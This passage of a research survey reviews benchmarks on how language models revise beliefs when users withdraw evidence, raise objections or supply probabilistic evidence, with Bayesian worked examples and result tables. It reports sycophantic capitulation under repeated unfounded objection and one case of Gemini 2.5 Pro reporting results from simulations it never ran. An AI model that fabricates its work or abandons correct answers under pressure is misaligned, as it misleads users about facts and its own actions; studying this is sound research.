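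Besides accuracy, Dhanda measures inertia (how often the model keeps its answer when the correct one changes), over-flipping (how often it changes an answer that should stay the same), and abstention (how often it answers "uncertain" after the edit).

| Model | Cases | Correct before | Correct after | Inertia | Over-flipping | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
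| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The smallest model's accuracy rose from 30 to 40 percent after the edit, but this doesn't show that it improved. It answered "uncertain" every time, which happened to be correct in 12 of the 30 cases, and the accuracy score alone would not have revealed this.

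Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the edit added support for the statement, but always wrong when the edit removed support or added a defeating fact. Qwen3-4B also failed every ProofWriter case in which the edit removed support, while Phi-4-mini got two thirds of them right. Dhanda argues that added support is easier to handle because the model can respond to the new premise, whereas after a removal it has to detect that something it relied on is missing.

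The samples are tiny, and Phi-4-mini's 10 percent over-flipping rate appears to come from a single case. Comparing two small models on different sets of problems also can't show much about scale, though Dhanda takes the similar results for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as evidence that size alone doesn't help.

DeltaLogic has a further gap, because the correct answer after a removal is always "uncertain". A model that answered "uncertain" whenever a premise was removed would get all of these cases right without checking whether the remaining premises still supported its conclusion. In the dinner example, it would ignore the empty shelf as soon as the user withdrew the budget. ReviseQA has the same gap, since it removes premises only in edits that change the answer.

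### The candidate who loses priority

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, fill this gap with pairs of withdrawals. Let E₀ be the original evidence and R the part that the user withdraws. The evidence left over is

E₁ = E₀ \ R

The correct answer is the one that follows from E₁. It matches the original answer in half of the cases and differs from it in the other half.

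In the simplest task, the model chooses among three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. Suppose the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, because 9 is the highest score.

To make the matching case, Park and colleagues swap B's score with another candidate's. If A has 9 and B has 7, the model should still pick B at first, then A after the withdrawal. The user's message about B's priority is the same in both versions, so the model can't get both right without using the scores.

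They adapted three existing datasets in the same way:

- In bAbI, the model reads that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, and says where she is. If the user withdraws the report about the kitchen, she is still in the garden. If the user withdraws the report about the garden, she is in the kitchen.
- In FOLIO, the model reads that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher, and says whether Milo is an animal. Withdrawing the premise about Anna changes nothing. Withdrawing the one about Milo makes the answer "unknown".
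- In ProofWriter, Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws only the fact that she is blue, it still follows that she is quiet. If the user withdraws both facts, it doesn't.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's own first answer stayed in the conversation. After the withdrawal, the model either answered directly or wrote a brief reason first. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy.

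| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On the priority task, models almost never made a mistake at first. After the withdrawal, they gave up the correct answer in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed the same. DeltaLogic found the opposite error in the Qwen models, which kept old answers when they should have changed them. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and problems differ, but they show that a test for one kind of error can miss the other.

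Written reasons raised accuracy by 27.8 points in the priority cases where the answer should stay the same, but about a quarter of the answers in those cases were still wrong.

bAbI shows the opposite pattern when models answer directly, with more errors when the answer should change. This is probably because of what a change requires. To move Mary back to the kitchen, the model has to find her previous location in the reports. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, it only has to say "unknown". With written reasons, the gap on bAbI disappeared.

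### Which errors are errors of revision?

The FOLIO scores partly reflect how willing a model is to say "unknown". The original answer is always true or false, and the changed answer is always "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" to everything after a withdrawal would score 100 percent when the answer should change and zero when it should stay the same. Gemma 3 4B came close, scoring 89.8 and 7.2 percent.

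In the bAbI cases and the FOLIO example where the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn statement never supported that answer. Anna's job, for instance, has nothing to do with whether Milo is an animal. The poor FOLIO results therefore suggest that models can drop a correct answer even when the withdrawn statement is irrelevant to it. Only the priority task and ProofWriter clearly test whether a model notices other support for the same conclusion.

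FOLIO also provides less evidence than 1,000 independent test questions would. The researchers made its 1,000 questions from 24 original problems by renaming people and things, reordering the premises and negating conclusions. If a model does poorly on a few of those 24, its score could drop substantially.

On ProofWriter, models were right only 52.7 percent of the time before the user withdrew anything, so weak logic may explain many of the later errors. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) that tests with known correct answers mix a model's ability to solve the task with the consistency of its beliefs. Park and colleagues score every answer, whether or not the model was right at first. The priority task is the most informative of the four because models' initial accuracy on it was almost perfect.

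Three of the ten models kept the right answer less than 6 percent of the time, and three did so about 90 percent of the time or more, so the average of 46.7 percent doesn't describe a typical model.

| Model, on the priority task | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
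| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

OLMo 3 abandoned the candidate almost every time, whatever the scores. Written reasons had a very large effect on Qwen3-14B and almost none on Mistral. For Gemma 3 4B and Llama, they improved one score and lowered the other, a trade-off also seen on Belief-R.

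Larger Gemma models did better, but Qwen3-14B did worse than Qwen3-4B, which scored 29.2 percent in cases where the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-32B nearly solved the priority task but kept only 40.8 percent of the answers it should have kept on FOLIO and 28.2 percent on ProofWriter. A model that does well on the simple task can therefore still fail when the remaining support for an answer is harder to find.

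### A withdrawn priority or a withdrawn candidate?

The models' written reasons partly explain their errors. In one problem, candidate S had priority and the highest score, 837, while X had 774. After the user withdrew S's priority, two Gemma models correctly said that the highest score now decided the outcome, but they chose X and gave 774 as the highest score. They had apparently removed S from the comparison along with its priority. Two Qwen models kept S in the comparison and correctly chose it.

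The same mistake gives the correct answer when the answer should change. If S's score is no longer the highest, a model that wrongly removes S and picks the best of the others will still choose the right candidate. The 93.1 percent average for those cases therefore includes an unknown number of right answers reached by bad reasoning.

On ProofWriter, models overlooked remaining support for a conclusion. In one problem, a rule and a fact still implied that the bald eagle is blue, but all five models in the comparison got it wrong. Llama found the rule but missed the fact. When the answer should have changed to "unknown", Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B correctly noted that nothing supported the statement any more, but then called it false. They confused withdrawing a claim with asserting its opposite, which are distinct in AGM theory.

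Repeating a question may also push models towards a new answer. People seldom ask again straight after getting a correct reply, so a model may treat the repetition as a sign that its answer was wrong. Asking again without withdrawing anything would show how much of the loss comes from the repetition.

### Telling models to reconsider

If models misunderstand what a withdrawal means, an explanation might help. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models, including "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." When the models answered directly, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful.

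On the priority task, the instructions about remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points from a baseline of 54.9 percent, but the general advice raised it by 7.0. Most of the gain from the instructions may therefore have little to do with understanding that evidence was withdrawn. On FOLIO, the same instructions lowered accuracy slightly. The models wrote new first answers for the baseline, so small differences could also reflect differences in those answers.

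The researchers also tested which part of the conversation the answer depended on by blocking the last input token from attending to the original evidence, the model's first answer, or both. In the priority cases where the answer should stay the same, the first answer was correct, so blocking it should have lowered accuracy if the model relied on it. Instead, accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

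On bAbI, accuracy with both parts blocked was 39.3 points lower when the answer should stay the same and 37.4 points lower when it should change. On FOLIO, accuracy differed little on average. The models may still have used the premises there, because other tokens could attend to them and pass the information on. Here too, the runs with full access had different first answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the blocking.

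### Training helps, mostly on the same task

Training worked much better than instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They trained a separate version of each model for each dataset, using correct answers to both kinds of case. They then took the versions trained on the priority task and tested them on the other three datasets. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

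| Test | Should stay, trained on the same task | Should change, trained on the same task | Should stay, trained on priority | Should change, trained on priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | +44.5 | +9.2 | – | – |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

After training on the priority task, every model kept at least 98.8 percent of the answers on that task that should not change. Little of this carried over to other tasks. The average gain on FOLIO was 6 points, but without Gemma 3 4B it would be about 1.7. Gemma's score rose by 23.4 points in cases where the answer should stay the same and fell by 12.4 in cases where it should change, so part of the gain came from a greater tendency to keep its answer.

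A model that had learned to check the remaining evidence should have improved on all four datasets. These models may instead have learned something narrower, such as continuing to consider a candidate after it loses priority. Park and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, found more transfer between two tasks. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, the model must list every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. One task is to find a rule for sets of three numbers, and the other is to find the fault in an electrical circuit from meter readings. In the number task, suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers are in ascending order" and "they add up to more than 10". If the user says that 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule, only the ascending rule still fits, because the numbers add up to 12 and so obey the other rule. If the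 user later corrects this to say that 3, 8, 1 obeys the rule, the model must drop the ascending rule and bring back the other.

They trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the overlap between the model's list B and the correct list B*:

reward = |B ∩ B*| / |B ∪ B*|

A list with the single correct hypothesis and one wrong one scores 0.5. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, so lower is better. A "stay" case adds evidence that does not change the correct conclusion, and an "update" case corrects earlier evidence.

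| Version | Rules, stay | Rules, update | Circuits, stay | Circuits, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 62.7% |
| Told to track its beliefs | 49.0% | 69.0% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 12.1% | 15.9% |

Training on the rules task cut failures on the circuits task by more than half. Both tasks involve crossing hypotheses off a list, which may be why the skill carried over better than it did from priorities to logic problems. Instructions had helped little before, and here they made the model slightly worse.

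Xu and colleagues' failure rates are high partly because a case counts as failed if the model makes the relevant mistake in any of several runs. A model that failed 30 percent of the time in each of three independent runs, for example, would have a reported failure rate of 66 percent. A "stay" failure also doesn't always mean that the model changed its conclusion, since a list that was wrong all along counts too.

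Some failures came after the model had apparently identified a correct hypothesis. When asked to rank all the hypotheses, untrained models sometimes ranked a correct one first but left it out of their list of hypotheses that still fit the evidence. More often, hypotheses that a correction should have restored stayed low in the ranking.

### What about stronger models?

Park and colleagues tested only models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and there seem to be no published results on their test for the leading commercial models. Two other studies provide the closest available evidence.

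In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus on 135 examples of the rule task and found substantial errors in all three. The examples also contained irrelevant remarks, such as appeals to authority, so social pressure may have caused some of the errors.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models, described as frontier models, against the AGM postulates in 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven did well on success and consistency, usually accepting the new information and avoiding contradictions. But they often violated inclusion and gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect, which resembles dropping candidate B along with B's priority. When the scenarios required several revisions in a row, models also kept beliefs that they should have withdrawn, so the same model could make both errors.

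Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over repeated revisions. Both date from early 2025, so a current model might do much better. The priority task would probably be too easy for a current model, since Qwen3-14B reached 97.5 percent on cases where the conclusion should stay the same after writing only a short reason. A more useful test would be longer versions of the ProofWriter problems, in which the user withdraws evidence several times and the remaining support takes several steps to find.

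## Do models change their minds by the right amount?

In AGM theory, a reasoner either believes a claim or doesn't, but much of the evidence in a conversation only makes a claim more or less likely. If the shop's website lists sea bass as unavailable, the assistant should become more confident that the shop has run out, but not certain, because the page may be out of date. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which its confidence should change.

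### The rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If H is the claim that the shop has run out and E is a piece of evidence, then

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = P(H) / P(¬H) × P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

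Suppose the assistant starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the shop has run out of sea bass. The notice on the website is four times more likely if it has, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. The user then mentions that a neighbour came home from the shop with sea bass an hour ago. That is half as likely if the shop has run out, so the odds fall to 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Then the user notices that the website belongs to a different shop. Only the neighbour's fish is still evidence, so the odds are 1 × ½ = ½ to 1, or 33 percent.

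An assistant that went back to 50 percent after the withdrawal would be ignoring the neighbour. Subtracting the 30 points that the notice had added would give 67 − 30 = 37 percent. That would also be wrong, because the same evidence moves a probability by different amounts depending on where the probability starts.

### Two checks that need no known answer

In most conversations nobody knows the likelihood ratios, so a tester can't calculate the correct belief. But the tester can still check two consequences of Bayes' rule.

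The order in which the assistant receives independent evidence shouldn't change its final estimate. The rule multiplies the odds, and 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4, so the assistant should reach 67 percent whether it hears about the website or the neighbour first. Evidence is independent here if, once you know whether the shop has run out, neither item tells you anything more about the other. Order does matter when it carries information, as when a user gives a budget of 80 pounds and then one of 50.

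The other check concerns the average of the beliefs the assistant might hold later:

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E) = P(H)

Suppose the website shows the notice 80 percent of the time when the shop has run out and 20 percent of the time when it hasn't. If the assistant starts out 50 percent confident that the shop has run out, it has an even chance of seeing the notice, which would raise its confidence to 80 percent, and an even chance of not seeing it, which would lower it to 20. The average is still 50. If the assistant expected to be more confident after looking, it should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value always equals its current value.

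Language models don't reliably pass either check. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a model can reach different results when given the same observations in a different order. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models violated the martingale property on simple statistical tasks. But passing both checks wouldn't prove much, because an assistant that never changed its mind would also pass them.

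### Getting a number out of a model

Either check requires a number for the model's belief. The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. If the answer is a single letter, the tester can instead read the probability the model assigns to each letter's token, or ask the question many times and count how often the model gives each letter. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares these three methods with a fourth, which converts hedges such as "probably" into numbers.

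Stated percentages can hide small changes in a model's confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that earlier research found models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80 and 100 percent and is usually a multiple of 5. A model that should move from 83 to 86 percent may say 85 both times.

Testers can also infer a model's beliefs from its choices, but they have to allow for how bad each kind of mistake would be. If failing to act on a true claim is r times as bad as acting on a false one, the model should act once the claim's probability passes 1/(r + 1). For example, if serving prawns to an allergic guest is 19 times as bad as leaving them out needlessly, the model should leave them out once the chance of an allergy passes 5 percent. Leaving them out therefore doesn't show that the model puts the chance above 50 percent.

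These methods don't always give the same result. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model stated for its choices differed from those its actual choices implied. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) compared stated probabilities with decisions more broadly, using nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, with the stakes described as a threshold, as penalties for errors or as a bet.

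Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 answers. For the strongest models it predicted them well, and the stated probability alone provided over 90 percent of that predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet, even with the same stakes. Asking a leading model for a probability therefore seems a reasonable way to measure its degree of belief, at least in one-off decisions like these.

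Whether the questions come in one conversation or several also matters. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to forecast related events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that would lose the model money whatever happened. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60 and 50 percent, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each that pays £1 if it wins. The model spends £1.10 in total and gets back at most £1.

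When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, they could do this in 3 of 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A tester who opens a new conversation for each measurement could therefore mistake ordinary inconsistency for a change of belief.

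Counting violations is a poor way to judge their size. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the profit a bettor could make from them. When GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock, the profit was at least 0.1 percent of the stake on 48 of 100 occasions and at least 1 percent on only 6.

### Learning what a traveller wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known test of updating over several rounds. A model recommends flights to a simulated user with fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of flights.

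There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. This ideal learner starts by treating them all as equally likely and rules out those whose preferences don't fit the choices so far. It picked the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. It can't reach 100 percent because five choices don't fully reveal a user's preferences.

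Most models learned little after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 percent and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40 to 42, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, rising from 45 to 58 percent. People who took the test also fell short of the ideal, going from 39 to 47 percent.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from a teacher that always recommended the right flight, and the other learned from the ideal learner, whose early recommendations were often wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds.

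| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

A model learns better from an ideal learner's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from the right answers, because the guesses always follow from what the user has chosen so far. After one round, nobody could work out the right answer from the evidence, so a model trained on it is learning to match something it can't know. Qiu and colleagues call training on the ideal learner's guesses Bayesian teaching.

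The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma, trained only on flights, improved from 37 to 66 percent at recommending hotels and from 54 to 73 percent at recommending products in an online shop. That is more transfer than Park and colleagues found with withdrawn evidence, perhaps because Qiu and colleagues' tasks all involve inferring someone's taste from their choices.

In a follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) applied the order check by shuffling the first four rounds. They found no significant change in how often the trained Gemma models agreed with the ideal learner. With the original order, agreement was 84 percent after Bayesian teaching and 69 percent after training on right answers. Similar averages could hide changes in individual answers, but order also made little difference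 to the beliefs the researchers decoded from the models' middle layers.

Those decoded beliefs help explain the difference between the two training methods. The model trained on right answers had less accurate beliefs about the user and made less use of them. Qiu and colleagues had seen something similar when they asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and let a program choose flights from the ratings. The program generally chose better flights than the models recommended directly.

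### Updates that are too small, too large or exact

Qiu and colleagues mainly score choices, which can hide how far a belief has moved. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, the researchers tracked probabilities turn by turn instead. In their simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicts the next flip after each. The researchers read the probability of "heads" from its tokens. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal estimate after h heads in t flips is

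(h + 1) / (t + 2)

After three heads in four flips, that is 4/6, or 67 percent.

Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights, the smaller ones often gave probabilities too close to 50 percent, while the larger ones often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 100. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models can over-update, but the question they were asked may partly explain the result. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction for the next flip is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be giving its best guess rather than overestimating the bias. Asking for the coin's bias as a percentage would help show which it is doing.

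All seven models are from older generations. Filbry and colleagues tested newer ones on a made-up science problem, in which a model has to identify a protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gives the starting probability of each of eight candidates and describes how likely each result is for each one, so a correct answer exists. They measured the distance between the ideal probabilities p and the model's probabilities q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

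KL = Σ p log(p / q)

This is zero when the two match and grows very large if the model almost rules out a candidate that still has a good chance.

Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly. The ideal learner, which also chose its own experiments, ended up assigning the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than the models did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal learner.

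In a harder version, the calculation needs a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it hadn't run. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner.

These results are much better than those of earlier studies, and they show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when given the numbers. In conversation, nobody tells the model that a neighbour's fish is half as likely if the shop has run out, so the model has to estimate that. The protein test also includes all the results so far in each prompt, so it doesn't test whether a model maintains a belief over a long exchange. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in games were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as the interaction went on.

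### Reasoning that strengthens the starting view

Reasoning can also do harm if a model uses it to build a case for what it already thinks. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the check on average beliefs into a test for this. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to forecast events, to consider opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and to decide whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

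change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The Martingale Score, M, should be zero, because a model's current belief shouldn't predict which way that belief will move next. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80 percent will tend to rise 5 points more per step than one that starts at 30 percent.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. A prompt encouraging critical thinking barely helped, lowering the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

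Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) notes that such errors bias the Martingale Score, but the bias should be downwards. If the judge rates the earlier belief 5 points too high, the measured change is 5 points too low, which pushes the score below zero.

A systematic error is more plausible. People often begin an argument cautiously and end it firmly, and models may have learned the same style. A model could assign a claim 80 percent probability throughout but word its opening paragraph more cautiously than its conclusion. GPT-4o would record this as a belief that grew stronger. Asking the model for a probability at each stage would show whether its stated belief also changed.

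He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment. The score detects when a model reasons its way to greater confidence in its initial view. It doesn't detect plain stubbornness, because a model that ignored every counterargument would never change its belief, so M would be zero.

In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse predictions. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and setups with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse. The study didn't establish the same link for paper decisions.

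### Why a model can be both stubborn and pliable

Some users complain that models won't admit a mistake, while others complain that models back down as soon as anyone objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both tendencies in the same models.

The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. In a second message, they presented advice from another model and stated that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy. In half of the runs, Gemma could see its own first answer. In the others, the researchers replaced that answer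 with "xx".

Suppose the model is 80 percent confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. The adviser is wrong 30 percent of the time, so Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 0.3/0.7, giving about 1.7 to 1, or 63 percent. The model should become less confident but keep its answer.

When Gemma couldn't see its answer, disagreement moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, while agreement moved it 1.1 times as far. In the example, moving 2.58 times as far would take the model's confidence from 80 percent to about 37 percent, and it would switch its answer.

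Gemma's overreaction is clearest when the adviser is 50 percent accurate. On a question with two answers, this is no better than tossing a coin, so the advice should count for nothing. Yet Gemma kept its answer more than half of the time only when its confidence was above 77 percent. With a 70 percent accurate adviser, the threshold should have been 70 percent, but it was 96 percent.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. Overall, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. The table shows how many percentage points its final confidence in the first answer was above or below the ideal.

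| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

These figures explain how a model can be both stubborn and pliable. Seeing its own answer makes it too confident, and an objection makes it lose too much confidence. When it can see its answer and someone disagrees, as in an ordinary chat, the two errors partly cancel out, so its average confidence is fairly close to the ideal even though it still gives the objection about twice the weight it should. A test of only this condition would miss both errors.

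Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. In a separate task, it had to pick which of two numbers was even, and its answer was then replaced with the wrong one. Gemma corrected it 74.5 percent of the time. The effect also disappeared when Gemma was told that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. That suggests a preference for its own answers, but it is strange that Gemma gave almost no weight to a similar model's answer, which is some evidence.

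Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential to criticism. They found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also preferred a visible answer, and that GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. They couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence because its token probabilities weren't available. All of these models are now old, and the researchers didn't study free-form conversation.

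### The same objection five times

A user who just says "I disagree" gives a model much less reason to change its mind than the adviser's accuracy does in Kumaran and colleagues' test. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which tests for it with 500 prompts of five turns each. Turn of Flip is the turn in which the model first abandons its position, and Number of Flips is how many times it changes sides. A model that gives in at turn two, recovers at turn three and gives in for good at turn four has a Turn of Flip of 2 and a Number of Flips of 3.

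In one part of the test, the user objects to the model's argument in exactly the same words every round. Suppose the model is 80 percent confident, and the user is twice as likely to object if the model is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule, the first objection should lower the model's odds of being right from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67 percent. The next four objections add almost no evidence, since someone who disagreed a minute ago will probably still disagree whether or not the model is right. If the model treated all five as independent evidence, it would divide its odds by 32 and end up at 11 percent.

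SYCON-Bench can show whether a model gives in to repetition. But *FIGS* (2026) points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never gives a valid reason, so every change of position counts as a flip. FIGS, another sycophancy test, also checks whether a model updates when the user does give a valid reason.

Five rounds may also be too few. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply. This is closer to a real argument but harder to score, because such a challenge may expose a genuine weakness in that reply.

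### Beliefs that move when nobody is arguing

A model's beliefs can also change during a conversation even when nobody is trying to change them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares what a model says and does in a new conversation and after a long one. It measures behaviour by which tools the model chooses to use, and it separates deliberate persuasion from material the model comes across while reading or doing research.

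A model may be right to change its belief after reading, since the material may contain good evidence. To measure drift alone, a tester could have the model read material unrelated to the question. Any consistent change in its belief would then be unjustified.

Smolin and Wilder found that a model's own reasoning can shift its beliefs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a chat program discards the reasoning between turns, the model may therefore form a different belief on the next turn even though the user has said nothing new.

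Talking to someone can have a similar effect. In another part of BayesBench, models read a Reddit post about a personal conflict one piece at a time and predicted whether the forum would blame the writer. They were more inclined to side with the writer when talking with that person than when only reading the same evidence.

### When the ideal assumes too much

Kumaran and colleagues' ideal reasoner treats the adviser's stated accuracy as correct. Doubting that accuracy would be reasonable, but it doesn't explain Gemma's results, because doubt should lead to smaller updates than the ideal and Gemma's were larger. Gemma probably didn't treat the second question as a sign that its first answer was wrong either, because being asked again didn't lower its confidence when the adviser gave no answer.

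Doubt about the speaker matters more in ordinary conversation, where people don't state how accurate they are. Suppose well-informed users are right 90 percent of the time, guessers are right half the time, and a user is equally likely to be either. On average, the user is right 70 percent of the time, so a yes-or-no claim from them has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose the user asserts something that the assistant gives only a 1 percent chance of being true. A well-informed user would say this about 11 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent of the time, so the chance that the user is well informed drops from 50 to 18 percent. The user's next claim, on another subject, then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

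A tester who assumed a fixed ratio would wrongly conclude that the assistant had underreacted to the later claim, when it had applied Bayes' rule to the speaker as well as the claim. BayesBench includes a medical task of this kind, in which some simulated patients exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down. The task has no exact answer to compare the models' answers with, because nobody can calculate how likely a particular patient is to choose particular words.

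An ideal learner with the wrong assumptions can do worse than the models it is used to evaluate. When Qiu and colleagues replaced their simulated travellers with 500 real people, the models trained by Bayesian teaching beat the ideal learner that had taught them. The ideal learner treated all preferences as equally common and assumed that people always follow their preferences, but the real people sometimes didn't. Untrained models did well from the first round, probably because their initial predictions already favoured cheap flights, but they didn't learn from later choices.

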